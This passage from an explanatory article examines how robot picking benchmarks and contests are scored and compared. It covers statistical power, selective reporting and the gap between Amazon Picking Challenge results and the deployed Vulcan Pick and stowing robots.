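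Gläßer and colleagues tested this with two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, which opened doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA Kallax shelves, the model used in the ACRV benchmark. Across all of each robot's layouts, Spot opened 88% of the drawers and Stretch 64%. But Spot opened only 65% on one small subset of layouts, and Stretch opened 71% on another. A laboratory that had tested each robot only on those layouts would have ranked Stretch above Spot.

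With six layouts for Spot and eight for Stretch, the test could reliably detect a difference in drawer opening only if it was at least 23 points, and the observed difference was 24. The test allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm, which is more lenient than usual. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many layouts.

Giving both robots the same layouts helps, because a hard layout lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. If half the layouts were shared, the detectable difference would fall from 23 to 18 points. This is a good argument for ACRV's stencils. However, the calculation assumes that a layout is equally hard for both robots. A bin of mesh pencil cups is much harder for a suction cup than for fingers, so its effect would not cancel out when comparing the two grippers. The result would also apply only to the layouts tested.

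Results also depend on who arranges the objects. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that lets outside developers test their programs on ten real robots over the internet. In their experience, the success rate could change from 0% to 100% with the same objects, task and program. They compared testers who had recorded the training examples, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the programs' developers. The developers got better results because they noticed where the robot had succeeded and put the objects in similar places in later runs. The newcomers' results varied the most.

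Yakefu and colleagues now overlay a reference picture on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. To compare programs, they also propose that the computer choose one at random after the tester has arranged the scene, without revealing which. Conditions could still change from day to day, but the tester couldn't favour one program.

The Toyota group used both precautions. Its testers ran every program on one scene, in random order and without knowing which was which, before setting up the next. Each program had 50 real trials for each task and set of conditions. Other staff checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. That error rate could matter when comparing robots two points apart, though hardly at 20 points.

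*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) points out that standard repeatability tests treat trials as independent, although real robots often drift over repeated movements. Such tests can therefore underestimate how many trials are needed. If a laboratory tests one robot in the morning and another in the afternoon, changes in lighting or wear can look like a difference between the robots. Alternating between them mostly avoids this.

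### What three consecutive runs guard against

The ACRV and CEPB benchmarks require three consecutive runs, mainly to stop laboratories from reporting only their best one. If a robot's true success rate is 70% and each run has twelve items, the best of three runs will average 81%. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three versions of each robot program 20 times per task and reported the best version, and it acknowledges that this made the published success rates too high.

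The rule also exposes intermittent faults, such as the one behind the run in which the robot of Leitner and colleagues never moved.

Requiring three consecutive runs does not stop a laboratory from repeating the whole series. If it ran three series with the 70% robot and published the best, the published average would still be about 76%. Registering each trial before it starts, as ManipulationNet does, prevents this selective reporting.

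The runs also usually take place in the same room on the same afternoon, with the same calibration. A robot that needs two hours of adjustment every morning could do equally well in all three runs. To detect such problems, a laboratory would have to spread the runs over several days and restart the robot each time. Three runs on a fixed ACRV layout also do not show how the robot would do on another layout.

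### Counting objects or counting grasps

A statistically convincing score can still mislead, because it depends on what the tester counts. The World Robot Summit's 2018 assembly contest included a kitting task, in which robots took parts out of bins and placed them in a tray. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (Hagelskjær, 2026) gives average contest success rates of 1.6% for a pulley and 10% for a drive shaft, two of the hardest parts. Hagelskjær's own system later completed all ten kittings of each part, and it also had to place them the right way round, which the contest did not require.

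The Wilson interval for ten out of ten is 72–100%, so chance can't explain the improvement over the contest averages. But the system averaged 2.2 grasps per pulley and 3.3 per shaft. If each grasp and the movement after it took 15 seconds, each shaft would take about 50 seconds.

Calling this a 30% grasp success rate would be equally misleading, because many of the extra grasps were deliberate. When the robot could not tell which way round a part lay, it turned the part over or moved it to a separate tray for another look, which made the final placement reliable. A buyer needs both the completion rate and the number of grasps, and preferably the time as well. The same is true of MIT-Princeton's 20 stowed items in 2017, which took 32 attempts according to *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping*.

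The comparison with 2018 has other weaknesses. The contest figures are averages over teams of very different ability, while the later figure comes from one system. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) reports that the team had two 30-minute kitting trials, including setup. According to *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019), teams thought the poor kitting results might be due to limited development time and the different skills the task required. Hagelskjær calls the new results preliminary.

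An earlier comparison is fairer because it covers the contest task itself. *Off-the-shelf bin picking workcell with visual pose estimation* (Hagelskjær, Lorenzen and Kraft, 2023) reports that the researchers' system scored higher than every team had in 2018. The researchers attribute this to better cameras and better software for estimating the parts' positions. Better technology probably accounts for much of the gain, but they also had five more years to study a known task.

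### What a ranking supports

In a contest with one official run per task, the best robot often doesn't win. Suppose robot A has an 80% chance of picking each item, robot B has a 70% chance, and each makes one run of twelve independent picks. A picks more items in 63% of such contests, B picks more in 21%, and they tie in the rest. If A faces seven robots like B, it finishes alone in first place about 21% of the time and ties for first another 23%.

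This calculation leaves out layouts and technical faults, which make real rankings even less reliable. According to Universität Bonn's *NimbRo Picking*, the robot that scored only 20 points in stowing in 2017 because its item weights were wrong had earned 150 in practice the day before, the highest score of any team. In 2016, MIT scored 10 points in practice and then 164 in the official stowing task.

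Cartman was fifth after the first two rounds and first in the final, but this rise need not be due to chance, because the final combined both tasks. *Benchmark Concept for Industrial Pick&Place Applications* (Vick, Rudorfer and Vonasek, 2021) warns that different tasks and conditions could reverse the ranking of two methods. Cartman's victory shows that it was the best robot in that final. The victory also makes it likely that Cartman was among the better robots in general, but is weak evidence that it was better than the runner-up.

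Large gaps are more informative than small ones. In 2015, TU Berlin picked ten of twelve items, MIT seven and Team Grizzly three. If two robots were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as ten to three only about 1% of the time, but one at least as large as ten to seven about 37% of the time. The contest is therefore evidence that TU Berlin's robot was better than Team Grizzly's, but not that it was better than MIT's. Even the comparison with Team Grizzly assumes that the picks were independent.

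The winner's score also probably overestimates what its robot can do, because coming first out of 26 teams usually takes some luck as well as a good robot. The Berlin robot scored about 30 points lower on average in its later runs than in the contest.

### One official run or many trials

A single official run has advantages. The team can't choose its best result, the judges have no stake in the outcome, and the robot has to work in an unfamiliar hall at a fixed time, which tests a kind of robustness that warehouse operators care about.

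One run gives a poor estimate of how often a robot breaks down. At the World Robot Summit, the team FA.COM took 50 minutes and seven restarts to assemble a belt drive in its official trial. *Robots Assembling Machines* reports that the team needed less than 20 minutes at an exhibition the next day. The official trial is a better guide to what to expect when installing such a robot, and the exhibition to how it will run once adjusted, although each result comes from only one assembly.

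Many repeated trials are better for comparing methods, provided the laboratory decides in advance how many to run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers typically manage only 10 to 60 trials per setting. If the result is unclear, they may be tempted to add a few more and test again. A laboratory that checks five times at equal intervals, using an ordinary 5% test each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good robots.

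Snyder and colleagues propose a sequential test instead. The laboratory sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, it uses the test to decide whether to declare one robot better or run more trials. If it reaches the maximum without enough evidence, the result is inconclusive. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

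*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to scores for partial progress, and reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number. In a picking test, a robot could earn part of the score for reaching the target and more for lifting it. This distinguishes robots in fewer trials because failed picks no longer all count the same. But the result depends on how the designer divides the points, and a robot can score for lifting an item that it then drops, which is of no use to a warehouse.

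A contest could combine the two approaches by giving each team several official runs on different days, using layouts the team has not seen and not letting it choose which runs count. This would take more hall time and judging. A less demanding option is to keep the single run for the prize and have the best teams repeat the task afterwards, as the Berlin team did on its own initiative.

### Checking a reported success rate

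Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend that researchers report the test conditions, several measures, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. Many papers omit even the basics. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on. A reader can check a picking result as follows:

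1. Find the number of successes and the total. Without them, a percentage has no margin of error.
2. Check whether the total counts items requested, attempts or grasps, and whether it includes aborted runs.
3. Calculate the Wilson interval, and treat it as the smallest plausible uncertainty.
4. Count the separate runs, layouts and days. If the runs differ widely, use the run as the unit.
5. Find out whether the laboratory fixed the number of runs in advance and reported all of them.
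6. See who arranged the objects and judged success, and whether they knew which robot they were testing.
7. For a comparison, check that both robots faced the same conditions and that the number of picks is large enough for the claimed difference.
8. Read the causes of failure, and check whether a single fault accounts for many of them.

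## Comparing competition results with robots at work in warehouses

Amazon has published detailed counts for Vulcan Pick, a robot that picked items for customers in a live warehouse. It handled more than 12,000 requests from October 2024 to March 2025. Amazon's contests had used a simplified version of this job, so the robot's results are a good test of what competition scores predict.

### Vulcan Pick's task and machine

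The pods in this warehouse are canvas shelves on metal frames, about 1 m wide and 2.5 m tall. A typical bin holds two to eight items, some of which may be identical. Elastic bands across the front and a lip along the bottom edge keep the items in while a mobile robot carries the pod.

The software compares the robot's camera images with pictures of the same product taken by other cameras in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon does not prepare a visual model of each product because the building stocks millions of different ones and the range keeps changing.

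A full station has five robot arms. Two pairs take items out of bins, and the fifth arm fills the totes. Park and colleagues describe how a pair handles a request:

1. One arm photographs the bin with a camera on its wrist. The other hooks the elastic bands and lifts them out of the way, which can take a force of 70 N, about the weight of 7 kg.
2. The camera takes another picture. The software outlines every item, works out which one is the target and judges whether anything lies on top of it or in front of it.
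3. The software generates about 1,000 ways of placing a suction cup on an item and discards those that would cause a collision or touch a neighbour.
4. The arm attaches the cup, moves the item to the middle of the bin to clear the metal frame, lifts it over the lip and pulls it out onto a conveyor.
5. The conveyor takes the item to the fifth arm, which puts it into one of six totes.

Amazon's Vulcan robot often has to work in contact with other items. Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* explains that sensors in the robot's tools measure force and torque along six axes, so it can back off before it presses too hard.

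### Why pulling differs from lifting

Taking an item off a shelf is more likely to drag its neighbours along than lifting it out of a box. If the item presses sideways against a neighbour with a force F, and the coefficient of friction is μ everywhere, the item can drag that neighbour with a force of at most μF.

When the robot lifts the target, the neighbour comes too only if μF is greater than its whole weight, W. When the robot pulls the target forwards, only friction with the floor of the bin, μW, holds the neighbour back, so it moves as soon as F is greater than W. If μ is 0.4, lifting drags the neighbour along only when F is more than 2.5 times its weight, while pulling does so when F is just above its weight. An item lying on top of the target doesn't touch the floor at all and can simply ride out. (The calculation ignores the walls and any other items.)

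An item that slips from a robot's grip while being lifted out of a box usually falls back in, but one that slips at the front of a shelf while being pulled out can fall to the ground, from over 2 m up if it was in a top bin. To prevent this, Vulcan Pick's conveyor moves to just below the bin, and a folding plate bridges the gap.

Pulling a box with a suction cup is less likely to tear it open than lifting it by the lid, because the floor of the bin carries most of the box's weight.

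### From 6,561 requests to 4,690 picks

Park and colleagues report what happened to every request that the warehouse sent to the robot from January to March 2025:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General system failure | 41 | 0.6% |
| Robot could not open the bands | 117 | 1.8% |
| Software found no safe way to pick the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
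| Robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Total | 6,561 | 100% |

The robot tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, an attempt success rate of 91%. Park and colleagues emphasise this figure. But the warehouse requested 6,561 items, so the order completion rate was 71%, and people had to pick the remaining 1,871 items.

Most of those 1,871 items never reached the extraction stage. For 8% of all requests, the software found no collision-free grasp, often because the item had only a narrow side facing the front. For another 7%, the target lay beneath or behind something else. In only 3% of cases, the software couldn't identify the target confidently.

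### The requests that never reached the robot

Even the 71% applies only to requests that had passed a filter. Camera towers around the warehouse regularly photograph the bins, and software uses these pictures to decide whether the robot is likely to manage each item. An item has to pass four checks:

- The software can identify it.
- Nothing obstructs it.
- It has enough free space around it to clear the lip and the metal frame.
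- It has a surface that the suction cup can hold.

The warehouse sends the rest straight to people. The towers have ordinary cameras that do not measure depth, and the elastic bands cover the bins, so the software has to estimate the shapes behind them. That is one reason some unsuitable items still reach the robot.

Before Amazon introduced the filter, planning failed on more than 60% of requests. If the robot had picked 91% of the remaining items, it would have filled at most about 36% of all requests.

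These figures also give a rough upper limit on how many requests the filter let through. Without the filter, the software could plan a pick for fewer than 40 of every 100 requests. With it, the robot attempted 79 of every 100 requests it received. The filter can therefore have passed at most about half of all requests, because if it passed 51 of every 100, the robot would attempt about 40 of them. This assumes that the planning software and the mix of requests stayed the same. If the software improved, the share could be higher.

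| Success rate as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| Items the robot tried to extract | 91% |
| Requests the warehouse sent to the robot | 71% |
| All requests, including those the filter removed | at most about 36% (estimate) |

Park and colleagues write that their solution handles up to 80% of customer requests. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate, unless that figure describes what the design should eventually achieve.

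Filtering is sensible because a person can pick an awkward item at once instead of waiting for the robot to fail. But an operator can also raise the success rate by making the filter stricter, without improving the robot. A buyer comparing two warehouse robots therefore needs to know how many requests each filter rejects.

### How the attempts failed

Staff checked each attempt by hand and sorted the failures:

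| Failure | Number | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Target stayed in the bin | 308 | 60 |
| More than one item came out | 121 | 23 |
| Item fell outside the conveyor | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong item came out | 16 | 3 |
| Item damaged | 7 | 1 |

The numbers add up to 472, five more than the number of failed attempts in the other table, perhaps because some attempts failed in two ways.

When the robot left the target behind, the cause was usually weak suction or the item hitting the lip, the frame or a band. Some items fitted the height of the bin so tightly that the lip pushed them back in. When several items came out, the target had often dragged a neighbour along, as the friction calculation would suggest. In other cases, the extra items had been standing so unsteadily that a small vibration brought them out.

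Wrong items were rare, partly because the filter had removed products that were hard to identify. The database also lists the contents of each bin, so the software only has to tell a few products apart. It still confused near-identical packages, such as black and white earbuds of the same model.

The camera keeps taking ten pictures a second while the arm moves, and the software tracks every item in the bin. If the cup loses its grip, the robot can find the target in its new position and try again, up to three times. If a neighbouring item is about to fall out, the robot pauses and puts the items back. Park and colleagues report 4,447 successes (86%) without these corrections and 4,690 (91%) with them, so the corrections prevented 243 of 710 failures.

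Both figures come from the same 5,157 attempts, so neither comes from a separate trial with the tracking switched off. A simpler robot could also have retried by taking a new picture after each failure. The five-point difference therefore measures the value of correcting mistakes, and continuous tracking may account for only part of it.

### Vulcan Pick and the 2017 winner

Park and colleagues mention that the winner of Amazon's 2017 contest, Cartman, had a 72% grasp success rate and took 30 seconds per attempt. It would be easy to conclude that warehouse robots have improved from 72% to 91%, but the two rates measure different things:

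| | Cartman | Vulcan Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72% | 91% |
| Where it comes from | 7.2-hour test by the team | three months of customer orders |
| Storage | open boxes, reached from above | fabric bins, reached from the front |
| Products | 17 | drawn from millions |
| Items left out | mesh pencil cup | items rejected by the filter or the planner |
| One attempt | one grasp | one pick, with up to three retries |

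The last row alone could explain the difference. If a robot succeeds with 72% of its grasps and can try each item twice, it picks 92% of the items (1 − 0.28² ≈ 0.92), provided the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, the second try would help less, because robots fail repeatedly on some items, as Cartman did with the scissors in its long test.

Other differences favour Cartman. It reached into boxes its own team had designed and picked from a handful of products, most of them very familiar. Vulcan Pick had to pick whatever Amazon sold from shelves that Amazon had designed for people.

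Order completion rates are also hard to compare. Cartman picked nine of the ten items on its order in the 2017 final, a higher rate than Vulcan Pick's 71%. But Cartman could spend most of its remaining time digging for one item, whereas Vulcan Pick gives up when it can't find a safe plan, so that the pod can move on.

The speeds can't be compared either, because Park and colleagues do not report how long a pick takes. The station ran for about six hours each weekday, which would be roughly 380 hours from January to March. That works out at about 12 successful picks an hour. Those hours include idle time and repairs, so the rate is a poor measure of how fast the arms can work.

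### Amazon's stowing robot

Amazon has published more extensive results for the reverse task, stowing. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had put more than 500,000 items into fabric pods at a large warehouse. The robot holds an item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, pushes the contents of the bin aside with a thin metal plank and feeds the new item into the gap.

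People examined the results of the latest 100,000 attempts:

| Result | All attempts | Item went into free space | Robot first had to make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Robot kept the item for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The defects were mostly items that fell on the floor (3.8% of all attempts). Damage occurred in 0.24%.

In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed and with these error rates, each robot would cause a defect about every five minutes. Speed alone therefore makes the robots look closer to replacing people than they are.

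The robot can also choose among up to 32 waiting items and up to 52 bins, and it can send the pod away when nothing more will fit. Robots had a similar choice in the stowing tasks in Amazon's contests, where they could start with the easiest item.

The contest task was harder in one respect, because the 2017 robots had to take each item out of a crowded tote. In the warehouse, one person does this for three robots at once, and also checks each item for damage, rejects unsuitable products such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor. The warehouse robots' 86% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with MIT-Princeton's 63% in 2017.

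### What the competitions left out

Romano told Robohub in 2014 that the contest should be a "simplified but applicable version of the real world problem". After the first contest, Romano, Correll and their colleagues listed packing density, speed and reliability as the things they had simplified. Under reliability, they included the chance to measure the shelf's exact position in advance. They suggested making later contests gradually harder in these respects. Amazon's warehouse results show how much each simplification matters and reveal a few that the list did not cover.

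Packing density affects both of Amazon's robots. The stowing robot's success rate is 24 percentage points lower when it has to make room for an item first. Obstructed items and grasps that would cause a collision account for most of Vulcan Pick's planning failures, even after filtering.

Dense storage can also make items harder for the picking robot to grip. According to Hudson and colleagues, the stowing robot tends to stand items upright, with the titles of books facing outwards so that people can find them. This saves space but leaves only a narrow side exposed for a suction cup. Park and colleagues are working on a blade with suction openings on its surface that could slide between two items and hold one by its broad side.

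The 2015 contest was lenient about speed because the organisers thought it unreasonable to expect robots to work as fast as people. They also feared that teams would fine-tune existing methods instead of trying new ones. That is a good reason for leniency in a research contest, but slow picks cost a warehouse money. Amazon designed its stowing robot for 300 items an hour, so even 224 an hour was about a quarter below the target.

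Contest runs lasted at most half an hour, too short to show how well a robot works over months. In its 7.2-hour test, Cartman needed help ten times, or about once every 43 minutes. Amazon wants its stowing robot to run for more than 20 hours a day, and at Cartman's rate it would need help about 28 times in 20 hours. In its early months, Vulcan Pick had calibration errors, interrupted communication between programs and damaged suction cups. By early 2025, system failures affected only 41 requests in three months, though the robot was still working six hours a day instead of around the clock.

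Contests also left out the handover of failed picks to people. When Vulcan Pick fails, a mobile robot has to take the pod to a manual station, and too many of these trips can cause congestion. If each failure adds work equal to c manual picks, as in the scoring measure used earlier, the robot saves labour as long as 0.71 is greater than 0.29 × c. The saving therefore disappears when c reaches about 2.5, not counting the cost of the machine.

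Contests rarely measure what a robot costs. Correll and colleagues note that their contest did not test how much space or power a robot used. Vulcan Pick's station takes up no more floor space than a manual one, but it needs five arms, and Park and colleagues do not give a cost per pick. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the robot would be a good investment, even if it picked every item.

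A contest involves too few picks to measure how often a robot damages items. Hudson and colleagues warn that a robot is commercially viable only if damage stays at very low levels. If each pick had a 0.24% chance of causing damage, only about one in twelve contests with 36 correct picks, as in 2015, would include any damage. People at Amazon stow more than 14 billion items a year, and the same rate there would mean about 34 million damaged items.

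### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Hogg (2025) reported that in May 2025 a Vulcan robot was at work in Spokane, Washington, and Amazon was testing another for picking in Hamburg. Amazon planned to install more in the United States and Germany in 2026, and then worldwide. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described Vulcan's use as limited.

*Huxiu's 百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题 (2026)*, the most recent account, is a Chinese business news site's report on an interview that Scott Dresser, a vice president for robotics at Amazon, gave to Ars Technica in October 2026. Amazon had more than a million robots, but most moved goods around, and only a few thousand were arms that handled products or packages. The company expected to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

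These company figures count machines, not successful picks. The success rates for Vulcan Pick in the same article are still those from January to March 2025, so they can't show whether the robot has improved since then.

The few thousand arms also include some with easier jobs, such as Robin, which lifts sealed packages from a pile on a conveyor. Huxiu reports that a program trained on records of earlier picks raised Robin's success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. Such a gain is worthwhile for a company that handles huge numbers of packages, but detecting it reliably would take nearly 5,000 picks with each program, far more than any contest provides.

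An announcement is weak evidence that a robot works well enough to keep. *Greenawalt's Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology (2025)* presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025. In February 2026, Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it will keep using the underlying technology. The note gives no reason.

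Park and colleagues name Covariant, Berkshire Grey, RightHand Robotics and XYZ Robotics as other companies that sell picking robots, but they cite only the companies' own web pages. They add that robots picking from conveyors, containers or pallets mostly lift items with suction, so gravity helps keep neighbouring items in place. Good results from such robots would not show that they could pick from a fabric pod.

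### Bins of identical parts

Robots do much better when every object in the bin is the same. In *Pickalo (2026), Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues* tested a robot arm with parallel jaws and an inexpensive depth camera on boxes full of shiny metal parts:

| Part | Picks per hour | Successful grasps | Cycles with no safe grasp found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 578 | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Cylindrical | 616 | 97.7% | 0.6% |
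| Complex shape | 612 | 96.1% | 3.0% |

The researchers then ran the robot 30 times for 30 minutes each, starting with about 350 cylindrical parts. It typically made 600 picks an hour with a 97% success rate and nearly emptied the box. It slowed in the last ten minutes because the remaining parts tended to lie near the walls, where the gripper did not fit well.

This is faster than the 400 items an hour that Correll and colleagues give for a person in a warehouse, but the robot could not do that person's job. It had an exact computer model of each part, about 1,000 artificial training pictures and a list of grasps prepared in advance. It could pick any part, so if it could not reach one, it took another picture and chose a different one, whereas Vulcan Pick has to give the request to a person. The metal parts could also withstand a knock from the gripper that might damage a packet of biscuits.

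The test took place in a laboratory, and a pick counted as successful regardless of how the part landed in the second box. A factory that needs every part the right way round would need another step. But 30 repeated runs are much stronger evidence than a single contest run, and they show that a robot with ordinary equipment can work quickly and reliably when the task is narrow enough.

Like Vulcan Pick, the robot also succeeded more often when it looked more than once. Its success rate over 30 minutes was 84% when it acted on a single estimate of a part's position and 96% when it waited until it had seen the part at least twice. Correcting or confirming a first estimate seems to help in both kinds of picking, though the overall success rates are not comparable.

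### Did the contests drive progress?

Park and colleagues call Amazon's contests a "driving catalyst" for robot manipulation, and some ideas from the contests reappear in Vulcan Pick. It holds items by suction, as most of the successful teams did. It also uses contact with its surroundings. This approach helped TU Berlin win in 2015, and Team Delft recommended it after avoiding it in 2016. Vulcan Pick also tries again when a grasp fails, as Cartman did.

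This resemblance does not prove that the contests influenced Vulcan Pick. Suction cups and force sensors existed long before the contests, and Amazon had a strong commercial reason to develop a picking robot regardless of them. Vulcan Pick also depends on general advances in computer vision, including two programs that did not come out of picking contests. One outlines objects, and makes fewer errors than the older program it replaced when several items lean against each other. The other is a recent video-tracking program, which the developers adopted because the previous method lost track of an item when it turned and showed a new side.

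Critics of the contests can point to how long it is taking to automate warehouse picking. *Amazon holds first ever Robotics Picking Challenge* (Vision Systems Design, 2015) noted that Amazon's automated warehouses had removed much of the walking and searching, but that commercially viable picking was still difficult. Correll and colleagues thought existing or near-future technology could automate this kind of work. More than a decade later, only a small fraction of Amazon's robots handle goods.

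Park and colleagues also criticise the robotics challenges of that period, including RoboCup and DARPA's contests. They argue that the artificial settings did not fully reflect the variety of objects or the reliability required in daily work, and that the robots were not built to run for long periods with little help. Hudson and colleagues make a similar point about Amazon's own contests. A warehouse robot must handle millions of products instead of dozens, often with only approximate data on their weights and dimensions, and must leave each item where someone can see and reach it later.

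These criticisms are a good reason not to use contest scores to predict how a robot will perform at work, but a weaker reason not to hold the contests. About half the teams in 2015 scored nothing even with sparsely filled bins. With bins as full as Amazon's, nearly every team would probably have failed, and the organisers would have learned little about which designs worked better.

The contests were also better at revealing problems than at selecting solutions. Shelf lips, wedged items, weak suction and neighbouring items in the way caused trouble both in the contests and in the warehouse. But the design of Cartman, the 2017 winner, did not carry over intact to Amazon's warehouses. Amazon kept its tall pods instead of switching to open boxes like Cartman's. It also could not retrain its vision program for every new item, as Cartman's team did, because it sells millions of products.
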